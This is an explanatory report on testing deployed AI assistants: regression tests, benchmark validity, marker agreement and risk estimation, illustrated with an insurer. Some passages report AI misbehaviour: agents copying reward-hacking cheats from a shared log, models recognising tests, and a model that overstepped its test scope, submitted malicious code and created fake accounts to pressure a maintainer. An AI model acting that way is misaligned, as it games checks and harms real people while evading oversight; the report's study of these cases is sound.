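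The results depend heavily on the model. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so these figures do not give a cheating rate for insurance work.

The mechanism could easily arise at the insurer, though. Suppose the vendor uses a team of agents that share a log of past answers, and still counts a question as resolved when the customer stops typing. If one agent's vague, discouraging answer makes a customer give up, the log records a success, and other agents might copy the approach. The vendor would not find this by testing one agent with an empty log, even with the same weights and instructions.

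### How many questions a regression test needs

In a regression test, an organisation repeats a fixed set of questions after an update to see whether the system has become worse. Suppose handlers judge 95% of the assistant's answers correct, and the insurer wants to find out if an update has lowered that to 92%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and is willing to get a false alarm from 5% of the updates that make no difference. If each version answers a separate random set of questions, the number needed per version is

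n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 1,050

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At six minutes an answer, checking 1,050 answers takes 105 hours. The insurer must do this twice for the first comparison, once for each version, but only once for each later update, because it can reuse its results for the old version. If an hour of a handler's time costs $50, each later update costs $5,250 to check. Checking monthly updates would take about two-thirds of one employee's time.

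That costs little compared with missing the problem. A three-point fall in accuracy means 3,000 more wrong answers a month, and if each costs $40 to correct, as the wrong forms did, the insurer loses $120,000 a month. But checking is expensive for a change that the vendor considers trivial, such as Anthropic's word limit, which was one new line of instructions.

The insurer can save money by giving both versions the same questions. Suppose the update changes 5% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy still falls by three points, but the insurer needs only about 610 questions to detect it. If each question has a yes-or-no answer about cover, a program can pick out the 43 or so answers that changed, and handlers can check those in a little over four hours. This comparison would miss an answer that still reached the right conclusion but no longer mentioned the deadline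 for claiming.

Comparing individual answers also reveals changes that total scores miss. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by about four points in 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the newer version had corrected some old mistakes and made more new ones. An insurer that compared only the two totals would not know which customers the new mistakes affected.

Smaller changes quickly become impractical to detect. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 8,150 questions per version. To detect a doubling of wrongful denials, from one answer in 10,000 to two, the insurer would need about 235,000 questions, more than it receives in two months. A regression test can therefore protect the insurer against a general decline, but not against the rare errors that harm its customers most.

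### Fixed versions, notice, staged release and rollback

The simplest protection is a fixed version, a dated copy of a model whose weights the developer does not change. A vendor that had stayed on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have avoided the changes that Chen and colleagues measured. But even with fixed weights, serving faults, the vendor's instructions and what an agent reads can still change how the system behaves. The developer also eventually retires the version.

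In 2023 OpenAI kept its fixed model versions available for only a few months, but they now last longer. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable, and it gave six months for GPT-5. But for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it lists a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown on 14 January 2027, three months later. It lists no reason for the shorter notice.

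Three months is enough to run one regression test, but the vendor may also have to rewrite its instructions for the new model and test again. If the vendor fine-tuned the old model on claims letters, it will lose that work, because OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with the model they came from. From January 2027 the vendor will not be able to start new training through OpenAI's self-service system. OpenAI advises customers to run the same requests on the old and new models before switching, which is possible only while the old one is available. The insurer should therefore save the old version's answers. It should also keep its test questions somewhere it controls, because OpenAI scheduled its own testing tool to close on 30 November 2026.

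A company between the developer and the vendor can add another deadline. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* warned the data platform's customers that requests for retired models, including Claude Opus 4, would fail after 1 May, an outcome that is at least easy to notice.

Developers can give notice of deliberate changes but not of faults they have not found, and a notice helps only if it is clear and reaches the insurer. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer using a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether a shutdown notice covered only that version or the whole family. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, but a deployer that does not know about the modification cannot ask whether it requires one.

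In a staged release, the vendor sends a small share of questions to the new version first. If the share is 5%, the insurer will have 1,050 answers from the new version after about six days. Suppose the update has raised wrongful denials to six in every 1,000 answers. The new version would make about six during the trial, compared with 126 if it had answered every question. Handlers who reviewed every denial in the trial would probably find them. However, only the organisation that controls a change can stage it, and a trial is useful only if it measures the right things. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first in 2025, and OpenAI's trial users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

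Rollback, or returning to the previous version, limits the damage once somebody has noticed it. The vendor can quickly restore its own earlier instructions if it has kept them. It can restore an earlier model only if the developer still offers that version, and it cannot repair the developer's servers.

Restoring the software also does not undo what happened while the bad version was running. Notes may remain in the assistant's memory, and bad examples may remain in a shared log. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent responsible, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Deleting the example might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

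Customers will also have acted on the answers they received. If the insurer logs which version of the model and instructions produced each answer, it can find the people affected. After three days on a bad version, it would need 50 hours to review about 500 denials of cover. Without the log, it would have to guess when the problem began.

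## Since 2024: doubts about what AI tests measure

A regression test shows whether a new version of the assistant scores lower than the old one. That helps the insurer only if the score reflects what its customers need. In the past two years, researchers have found faults in the tests themselves, many of which the insurer could not fix by adding more questions.

### From a concept to a score

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) uses a scheme by Wallach and colleagues to describe how a test turns a broad idea into a number. The process starts from a background concept, such as "accuracy", which people understand differently. Someone then chooses one precise definition for a particular purpose, builds a test on it, and obtains a score.

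The insurer might define an answer as accurate if an experienced claims handler, with the policy in front of her, would say the same about cover, deadlines and forms. It might then test the assistant on 500 past questions, with instructions for marking the answers, and get a score of 95%. Something can go wrong at each step without changing that score. The definition leaves out tone, so an assistant that encourages an angry customer to expect money can still score well. Last year's questions include nothing about this year's flood policy, and a tired handler marking the answers may overlook a wrong deadline.

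Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is how consistently a second marker or a second run gives the same result. Validity in real use is how well the results hold for actual customers.

A test can be perfectly reliable and still invalid, like the American health care model that measured patients' need by their past spending.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda developed from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, called precise and repeatable measurement of AI risk an important open area of research. It said better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins.

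### Reviews of existing benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test items with a method of scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covers 445 articles, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The selection started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final set.

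The experts then answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its authors made for it. These were some of the results:

| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
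| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned ideas that people define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Many benchmarks also used whatever test items were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it tested the assistant on the sample questions in its staff training manual.

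The percentages are approximate because when two experts reviewed the same article, they agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at scores instead of articles. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and benchmarks that measure different things should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity).

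Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. When two benchmarks were both meant to measure bias, or both meant to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, the correlation between their rankings was often close to zero or negative. A vendor could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model happens to do well. Among capability benchmarks, however, tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities.

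One question in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for commercial models, so an insurer that used it to show equal treatment of its customers might be relying on a measure of reasoning instead.

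Results also depended on the format of the test, since benchmarks that used a language model to grade answers tended to agree with each other whatever they were meant to measure. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because safety may have several parts that vary independently. If it does, a single safety score hides the differences between those parts.

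A third review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those base the distinction on more than the benchmark developers' own judgement. Most of these benchmarks would count a wrong form and a wrongly denied claim as one failure each.

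### Who marks the answers

AI agents are especially hard to score because the test must often simulate the customer as well as judge the result. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between markers.

The correction matters when most answers are right. Suppose two handlers each mark 95% of the assistant's answers correct. If they did so at random, they would still agree on most of them:

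agreement by chance = 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

If they actually agree on 93%, that sounds impressive, but it is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (93 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5) ≈ 0.26

Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two people reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84. A program that searched answers for expected words scored 0.05 against them, barely better than chance. A single language model scored 0.57, but a panel of three scored only 0.43, so adding judges does not necessarily help.

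Many agent tests avoid disagreement by using one fixed rule, such as comparing a database before and after the agent's work. Such a rule always scores the same result the same way, so checking its consistency can't reveal its mistakes. Caban reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking unchanged.

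Caban also claims that about 80% of the papers use measures of agreement badly or not at all. This figure is less reliable than the count of 26. Caban checked the coding with three language models, and the four raters' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%. Their corrected agreement was 0.55, below the 0.67 Caban recommends even for exploratory work. Caban also chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the percentage is a poor estimate for the whole field.

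Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, measured how much the choice of marker can change a result. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, built software that writes test scenarios, has one language model play the user in a six-turn conversation with the system, and has another judge the transcript. They used it to test for deception, such as inventing evidence. With 120 conversations per system, the share that each judge considered free of deception was as follows:

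| Judge | Testing GPT-5.5 | Testing Opus 4.7 | Testing Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

All three judges assessed the same transcripts against the same ten criteria. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first. They gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same total but differed on 26 of its 120 conversations. Opus 4.7 more often flagged the system for giving way to pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual slips.

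GPT-5.5's score as the tested system rose from 82% to over 90% when GPT-5.5 replaced Grok 4.3 as the user. Telling the judge to flag only clear evidence of deception also raised the score above 90%. The insurer could not tell from disagreement between judges which one was right, so it would still need its handlers to mark a sample.

### What 300 clean answers can rule out

Suppose the definition and the marking are both sound. The vendor tests the assistant on 300 questions and finds no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is *p*, the chance of this result is

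chance of no failures in 300 = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1%, this comes to about 5%, so the vendor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At 100,000 questions a month, a perfect test result is compatible with up to 1,000 bad answers. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit, and it also gives the earlier limit of 600 wrongful denials a month after 500 clean answers.

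This calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what customers ask, that failures are independent, and that the handlers marking the answers catch every bad one. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 2,000 bad answers a month. If the vendor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the assistant gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the test contains only 30 independent questions and the limit rises to 9.5%, or 9,500 bad answers a month. Software that generates hundreds of scenarios from a few templates has the same weakness, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that this can make error margins too narrow.

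A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, because software usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose a question about flood cover gets a wrong answer on one attempt in five. A single run has a 20% chance of finding the problem, and five runs have a 67% chance. When Fogliato and colleagues repeated their conversations three times without changing any settings, the compliance rate ranged from 82% to 87%. A vendor could therefore report a rise from 82% to 87% after an update that made no meaningful difference.

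Repeated runs are not a substitute for more questions, though. The variance of an average score, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

variance of the score = B / n + W / (n × k)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *k* is the number of runs per question, *B* measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and *W* measures how much answers to the same question vary. The table shows what the insurer would get for its money if the assistant were right 95% of the time, with *B* at 0.0375 and *W* at 0.01.

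| Test | Answers to mark | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, one run each | 300 | 1.26 points |
| 300 questions, five runs each | 1,500 | 1.15 points |
| 1,500 questions, one run each | 1,500 | 0.56 points |

Running a new question improves an estimate of overall accuracy much more than repeating an old one. But repeated runs show which questions the assistant answers inconsistently, which helps with repairs. A sensible plan is to run many questions once and repeat those where an error would do a customer the most harm.

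### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, with invented company names or an obvious temptation, and models' training data contains many descriptions of tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for chance.

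A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. If it does, it may act more carefully because it expects somebody to check, which makes the test results too optimistic. Or it may do things it would otherwise avoid because it assumes nothing in the test is real.

The second possibility became a practical problem for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with internet access and with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted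 malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulated copies of the original test. As in the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

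A model that believes the people in a replay are simulated is correct, even if its reasons are poor, but the same belief was false in July. A tester therefore cannot dismiss an attack just because the model thought it was harmless, since the model may think the same about an attack on real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

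Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but mentioned more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. Counting attacks cannot settle this, because either one would reduce the number.

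The original figure is also imprecise. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The figure also applies to a test with open internet access and weakened safeguards, not to an ordinary customer's use of Claude.

The insurer has an easier task than AISI because it can test with real questions. It could change the names and dates in past customer questions, mix the questions into the assistant's normal traffic, and compare the answers with those from a formal test. If the assistant mentioned exceptions to cover more often in the formal test, the formal score would overstate its performance in normal use.

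### When models outgrow the tests

A test also loses value when every leading model does well on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close together to rank them.

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report, tries to avoid this with a measure that has no upper limit. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model completes half of the tasks, which it calls the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

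METR then has to keep finding longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, which would cost $320,000 at $100 an hour. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so they are less certain just as the models are becoming more capable.

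The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. A company that measured only what a computer can check would therefore overestimate how well models do on tasks that depend on judgement.

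Much of the insurer's work can be checked against a policy document, so saturation is less of a worry there. But if two vendors both score 99% on simple questions, the insurer should compare them on disputed claims, even though those take longer to mark.

### Comparing a system with people

Like a time horizon, Waymo's comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers is a kind of human baseline, but it concerns injuries instead of test scores. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

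The result depends on whether the human drivers are comparable. To build the human group, analysts can take police-recorded crashes in the same cities, divide them by the miles people drove there, and adjust for the types of road and vehicle. If the human drivers had four recorded injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, compared with about 194 for Waymo. Over that distance, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

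A poor match between the groups could still distort the figure. Police never hear about some human crashes, whereas a company operating driverless cars under close scrutiny probably records nearly all of its own. If police recorded only two-thirds of human crashes, the real human rate would be six per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 88%. But Waymo's cars might drive on safer streets or in better weather than the average driver. If people had only two crashes per million miles under those conditions, the reduction would be 64%.

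The average human driver may also be the wrong standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver would want a comparison with careful drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself and benefits from a good result, so its choice of human group deserves scrutiny. Still, the example shows that a useful baseline is possible when the outcome is clear and someone counts it for both the cars and the human drivers.

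The insurer's error rates for its staff and for the assistant came from different sources, so it cannot compare them. For a fair comparison, it could give the same 1,000 past questions to the assistant and to ordinary staff, who could look up policies and consult colleagues as usual. Handlers would then mark all 2,000 answers without being told who wrote them, which would take 200 hours. They might still recognise the assistant's style, so the insurer could remove greetings and formatting first.

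### Reading the model's internal activity

Some of these problems would be less serious if testers could see why a model gave an answer. If a model recognised a test without saying so in its output, testers might still be able to detect this in its internal calculations. Interpretability researchers study those calculations, which consist of millions of numbers with no obvious meaning.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, announced that the team had found it hard to produce a complete explanation of how a model works, and would now concentrate on safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

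That is a credible judgement, since Anthropic would gain from claiming more. A tool that turns internal activity into text is also a measuring instrument, so someone has to validate it. If the text indicates that the model suspects a test, researchers need independent evidence of this, and the model's own account may be wrong. The insurer could not use such a tool, because it has no access to the internals of the model it rents. It could ask whether the developer uses one, and treat a reassuring answer as a supplement to its own tests.

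### Better tests and explicit arguments

NIST addressed evaluation methods in two documents in early 2026. Its draft on automated benchmark tests of language models covers setting an objective, choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. Its companion document on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. An assistant that answers 294 of 300 test questions correctly is 98% accurate on those questions, but its accuracy on similar questions from customers could easily be a percentage point or two lower. Statistics can express that uncertainty, but they cannot correct for a benchmark that tests the wrong things.

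ASSERT addresses a different part of the problem by recording every choice in a written specification. A language model drafts the definition and the marking criteria, and people edit them before any test runs. The specification also records which model played the user, which one judged and how much evidence the judge required. If the vendor's score dropped from 90% to 82%, the insurer could check whether the assistant or the judge had changed. But the definition can still be poor even when the record is complete. And since language models write the scenarios, play the user and mark the results, they may all miss the same problems.

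Bean and colleagues recommend that authors justify each link from the definition to the final claim. Their checklist covers, among other things, whether the items are representative, whether models may have seen them in training, and what kinds of error occur. The insurer could write a short validity argument like this for its own test.

| Link | What the insurer claims | What would count against it |
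|---|---|---|
| Concept to definition | An accurate answer gives the cover, deadline and form as the policy does | Complaints about something the definition leaves out |
| Definition to questions | The 1,000 questions are a random sample of last quarter's | A new policy that none of them mentions |
| Answers to marks | Different handlers would give the same mark | Low agreement after correcting for chance |
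| Score to real use | The assistant does as well with customers as in the test | More errors in live answers than in test answers |

The last column is the most valuable because it commits the insurer to looking for evidence that its test is wrong. A manager might need a day to write the argument, and most of the evidence would come from work the handlers already do. Checking agreement between markers would take an extra 20 hours if a second handler re-marked 200 of the answers.

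Caban proposes minimum levels of agreement, rising to 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. The exact numbers are largely convention, but evaluators would have to report agreement to meet them. Caban also cites a study in which three psychiatrists could not agree on how to score AI responses about mental health. Caban argues that evaluators in such a case should accept that nobody has yet defined the property well enough to measure it, rather than lower the standard.

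### Uses for an imperfect test

A defender of current tests could reply that a score does not have to be exactly right to be useful. If the insurer's handlers miss half of all bad answers, assistants with error rates of 4% and 8% will appear to have rates of 2% and 4%, but the insurer will still choose the better one. Similarly, a fixed test can show that something changed after an update even if nobody is sure what the test measures.

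The argument is sound if the test has the same fault for every system. In the deception study the fault differed between systems, and the choice of judge determined which model came first. Rankings on many safety benchmarks conflict in a similar way. Comparing two versions of one system is safer because more of the faults stay the same, but an update can still change how an answer looks to the marker, as happened in 2023 with the formatting symbols in GPT-4's answers.

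Fogliato and colleagues suggest comparing the gap between two systems with the shift that a reasonable change in the test would cause. If one vendor's assistant scores 94% and another's 91%, but changing the judge moves either score by ten points, the insurer should choose on price or contract terms instead. If the scores are 94% and 70%, and three judges all rate the first higher, the insurer can be fairly confident in the ranking.

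The insurer cannot tell from a ranking how many customers will wrongly give up a claim. The better of two assistants may still be unacceptable. To turn an assistant's score into a probability of harm, the insurer also needs evidence about what customers ask and what they do with the answers.

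## Since 2024: estimating likelihood and deciding how much risk is acceptable

To turn a test score into a probability, the insurer needs to know how often the tested situation arises. Yu and colleagues criticise benchmark developers who present failure rates as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in real use.

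The same method works for wrongful denials. Suppose the assistant wrongly denies cover in 5% of its answers about the flood exclusion, and 0.2% of customers' questions concern that exclusion.

chance that an answer is a wrongful denial = 5% × 0.2% = 1 in 10,000

At 100,000 questions a month, this gives ten wrongful denials. After a flood, the share of such questions might rise to 4%. The same assistant would then make 200 wrongful denials a month, on claims worth $4 million.

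### Why rare failures are harder

This calculation works for a mistake that testers can reproduce, but not for a failure that nobody has seen yet, such as one that costs the insurer $50 million at once. If the assistant runs for two years without such a failure, the insurer learns very little, because even a yearly probability of 78% would leave a 5% chance of two clean years. To be 95% confident that the probability is below 1% a year, the insurer would need about 300 clean years. Twenty insurers could reach that total by pooling 15 years each, but only if their failures were independent, and they would not be if the insurers used the same model.

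Other companies' accidents help only a little in estimating likelihood. The survey *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) points out that public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on voluntary reports. They may therefore contain the most publicized incidents instead of the most probable or most severe ones.

The system also changes while people collect evidence about it. Testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. An assistant that can only answer questions cannot pay a fraudulent claim, but it might be able to after the vendor connects it to the payments system.

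Criminals also change their methods. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Clop ransomware group, which used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly only steals them. An estimate based on past encryption attacks would miss this change. Attackers disclose very little about their failures, so researchers struggle to work out what share of attacks succeed.

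Finally, some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to count. If unclear answers led 25,000 customers a month to waste $10 each on cover they already had, together they would lose $250,000 a month. That is more than the $200,000 a month from wrongful denials, but few people would complain about losing $10.

### Seventeen assessments and one likelihood

Executive Order 14110 gave nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies. In December 2024 GAO checked the 17 resulting assessments for six activities it considered essential.

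| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 |

Most assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible impacts, but only one gave the likelihood of a threat. None measured the level of risk, which requires both likelihood and magnitude. This made it harder to choose remedies. The agencies listed precautions such as backup systems and kill switches, but ten assessments did not connect them to particular risks and the other seven did so only partly.

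The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data. GAO also blamed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had not asked for likelihood in its template. A template that included likelihood would have shown that the estimates were missing, but an agency with no data and 90 days might have entered a guess.

In August 2024, DHS issued a new template that allowed for percentages or rankings but still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed to fix this and expected to issue further guidance by 31 March 2025. According to GAO, DHS later attributed the delay to a government-wide review of infrastructure policy, and as of February 2026 it expected to finish by 31 March 2027.

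### A $60,000 control

Suppose the insurer's advisers put the yearly probability of the $50 million failure somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

lowest expected loss = $50 million × 1/10,000 = $5,000 a year

highest expected loss = $50 million × 1/100 = $500,000 a year

The insurer could have its handlers check another 1,000 answers a month, which would cost $60,000 a year at six minutes an answer and $50 an hour. If we assume for simplicity that this would prevent the failure entirely, the insurer would spend $12 to avoid each dollar of expected loss at the low end, while each dollar it spent would avoid more than $8 of expected loss at the high end.

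The control breaks even at a 0.12% probability of failure, or about 1 in 833. The insurer therefore needs a good reason to think the probability is above or below that figure, not an exact estimate. If the control only halved the probability of failure, the break-even point would be about 1 in 417.

The range has two reasonable midpoints, and they lead to opposite decisions about the control. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 0.5%, which gives an expected loss of $252,500 and makes the control well worth buying. The other midpoint is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end. It gives an expected loss of $50,000, which makes the control slightly too expensive. The insurer should use the ordinary average if it considers the two ends equally likely, and a lower figure if it thinks the low end is much more likely.

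An insurer with only $40 million in capital might sensibly buy the control even if the likelihood of failure were 1 in 1,000, because the failure would bankrupt it. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established technique for this, risk-bearing capacity, in which an organisation works out how much risk it can take without endangering its stability.

### Asking experts for numbers

Where records are scarce, engineers in industries such as nuclear power ask experts to estimate probabilities. Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit group, did this for nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. Their basic formula is

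yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 20 criminal groups each tried five times a year to extract customer records from the insurer's assistant, there would be 100 attempts a year. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and each success cost $500,000, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected loss would rise to $200,000 a year.

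The researchers first estimated each factor without AI. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. After discussing their answers, they estimated again. A computer drew many random values from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

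The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Experts whose guesses were further from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were probably too confident. One expert apparently ignored the starting estimate, which assumed no AI, and gave a figure a third as large.

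To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The results suggested that current AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers attribute the apparent fall in the other two partly to the model's tendency to give ranges that were too narrow. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

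That advice is sound because errors multiply. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the result would still typically be off by a factor of nine. The insurer needs to know whether the likelihood is above or below 1 in 833, and an estimate this rough could easily fall on the wrong side.

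There are still good reasons to write the numbers down. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, people can see it was wrong and revise it. A prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to disprove. Numbers also help people find where they disagree. Two managers who disagree about the $60,000 control might find that they differ only on how many criminals will try to attack the assistant, and could look for evidence on that. The method does not suit every risk, and its developers do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

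### Capability thresholds and safety margins

Most leading AI developers use capability thresholds instead of estimating probabilities. They decide in advance to add certain safeguards or withhold a model if it can do a certain dangerous thing in a test. The insurer could similarly require staff to approve every payment once the assistant is technically able to make one. It could apply this rule on the first day, without knowing how often the assistant would pay the wrong person.

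The main advantage is that a developer can test for a capability before any harm occurs. But the developer has not measured the risk, so it cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are sufficient. The same capability may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An assistant that can pay claims of up to $50 poses much less risk than one that can pay $50,000, though both would cross the insurer's threshold. Some harms, such as discrimination against customers, may not depend on the model becoming more capable.

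Some developers instead ask how much risk a new model adds compared with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this approach can let total risk grow unnoticed. If a developer accepted 10% more risk with each release, the risk would more than double after eight releases. A principle in European transport regulation avoids this by requiring that a new system be no riskier than the existing state of the art.

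A safety margin allows for errors in the measurements. The insurer might accept at most 4% wrong answers, but launch the assistant only if a test finds no more than 2%. If the handlers missed a quarter of the wrong answers and customers' real questions caused a third more errors than the test questions, the true rate would be about 3.6%, and the margin would be just large enough. If they missed half the wrong answers, the true rate would be 5.3%. To choose a good margin, the insurer therefore needs some idea of how wrong its test could be. A very large margin is safer, but might keep a useful assistant from customers for years.

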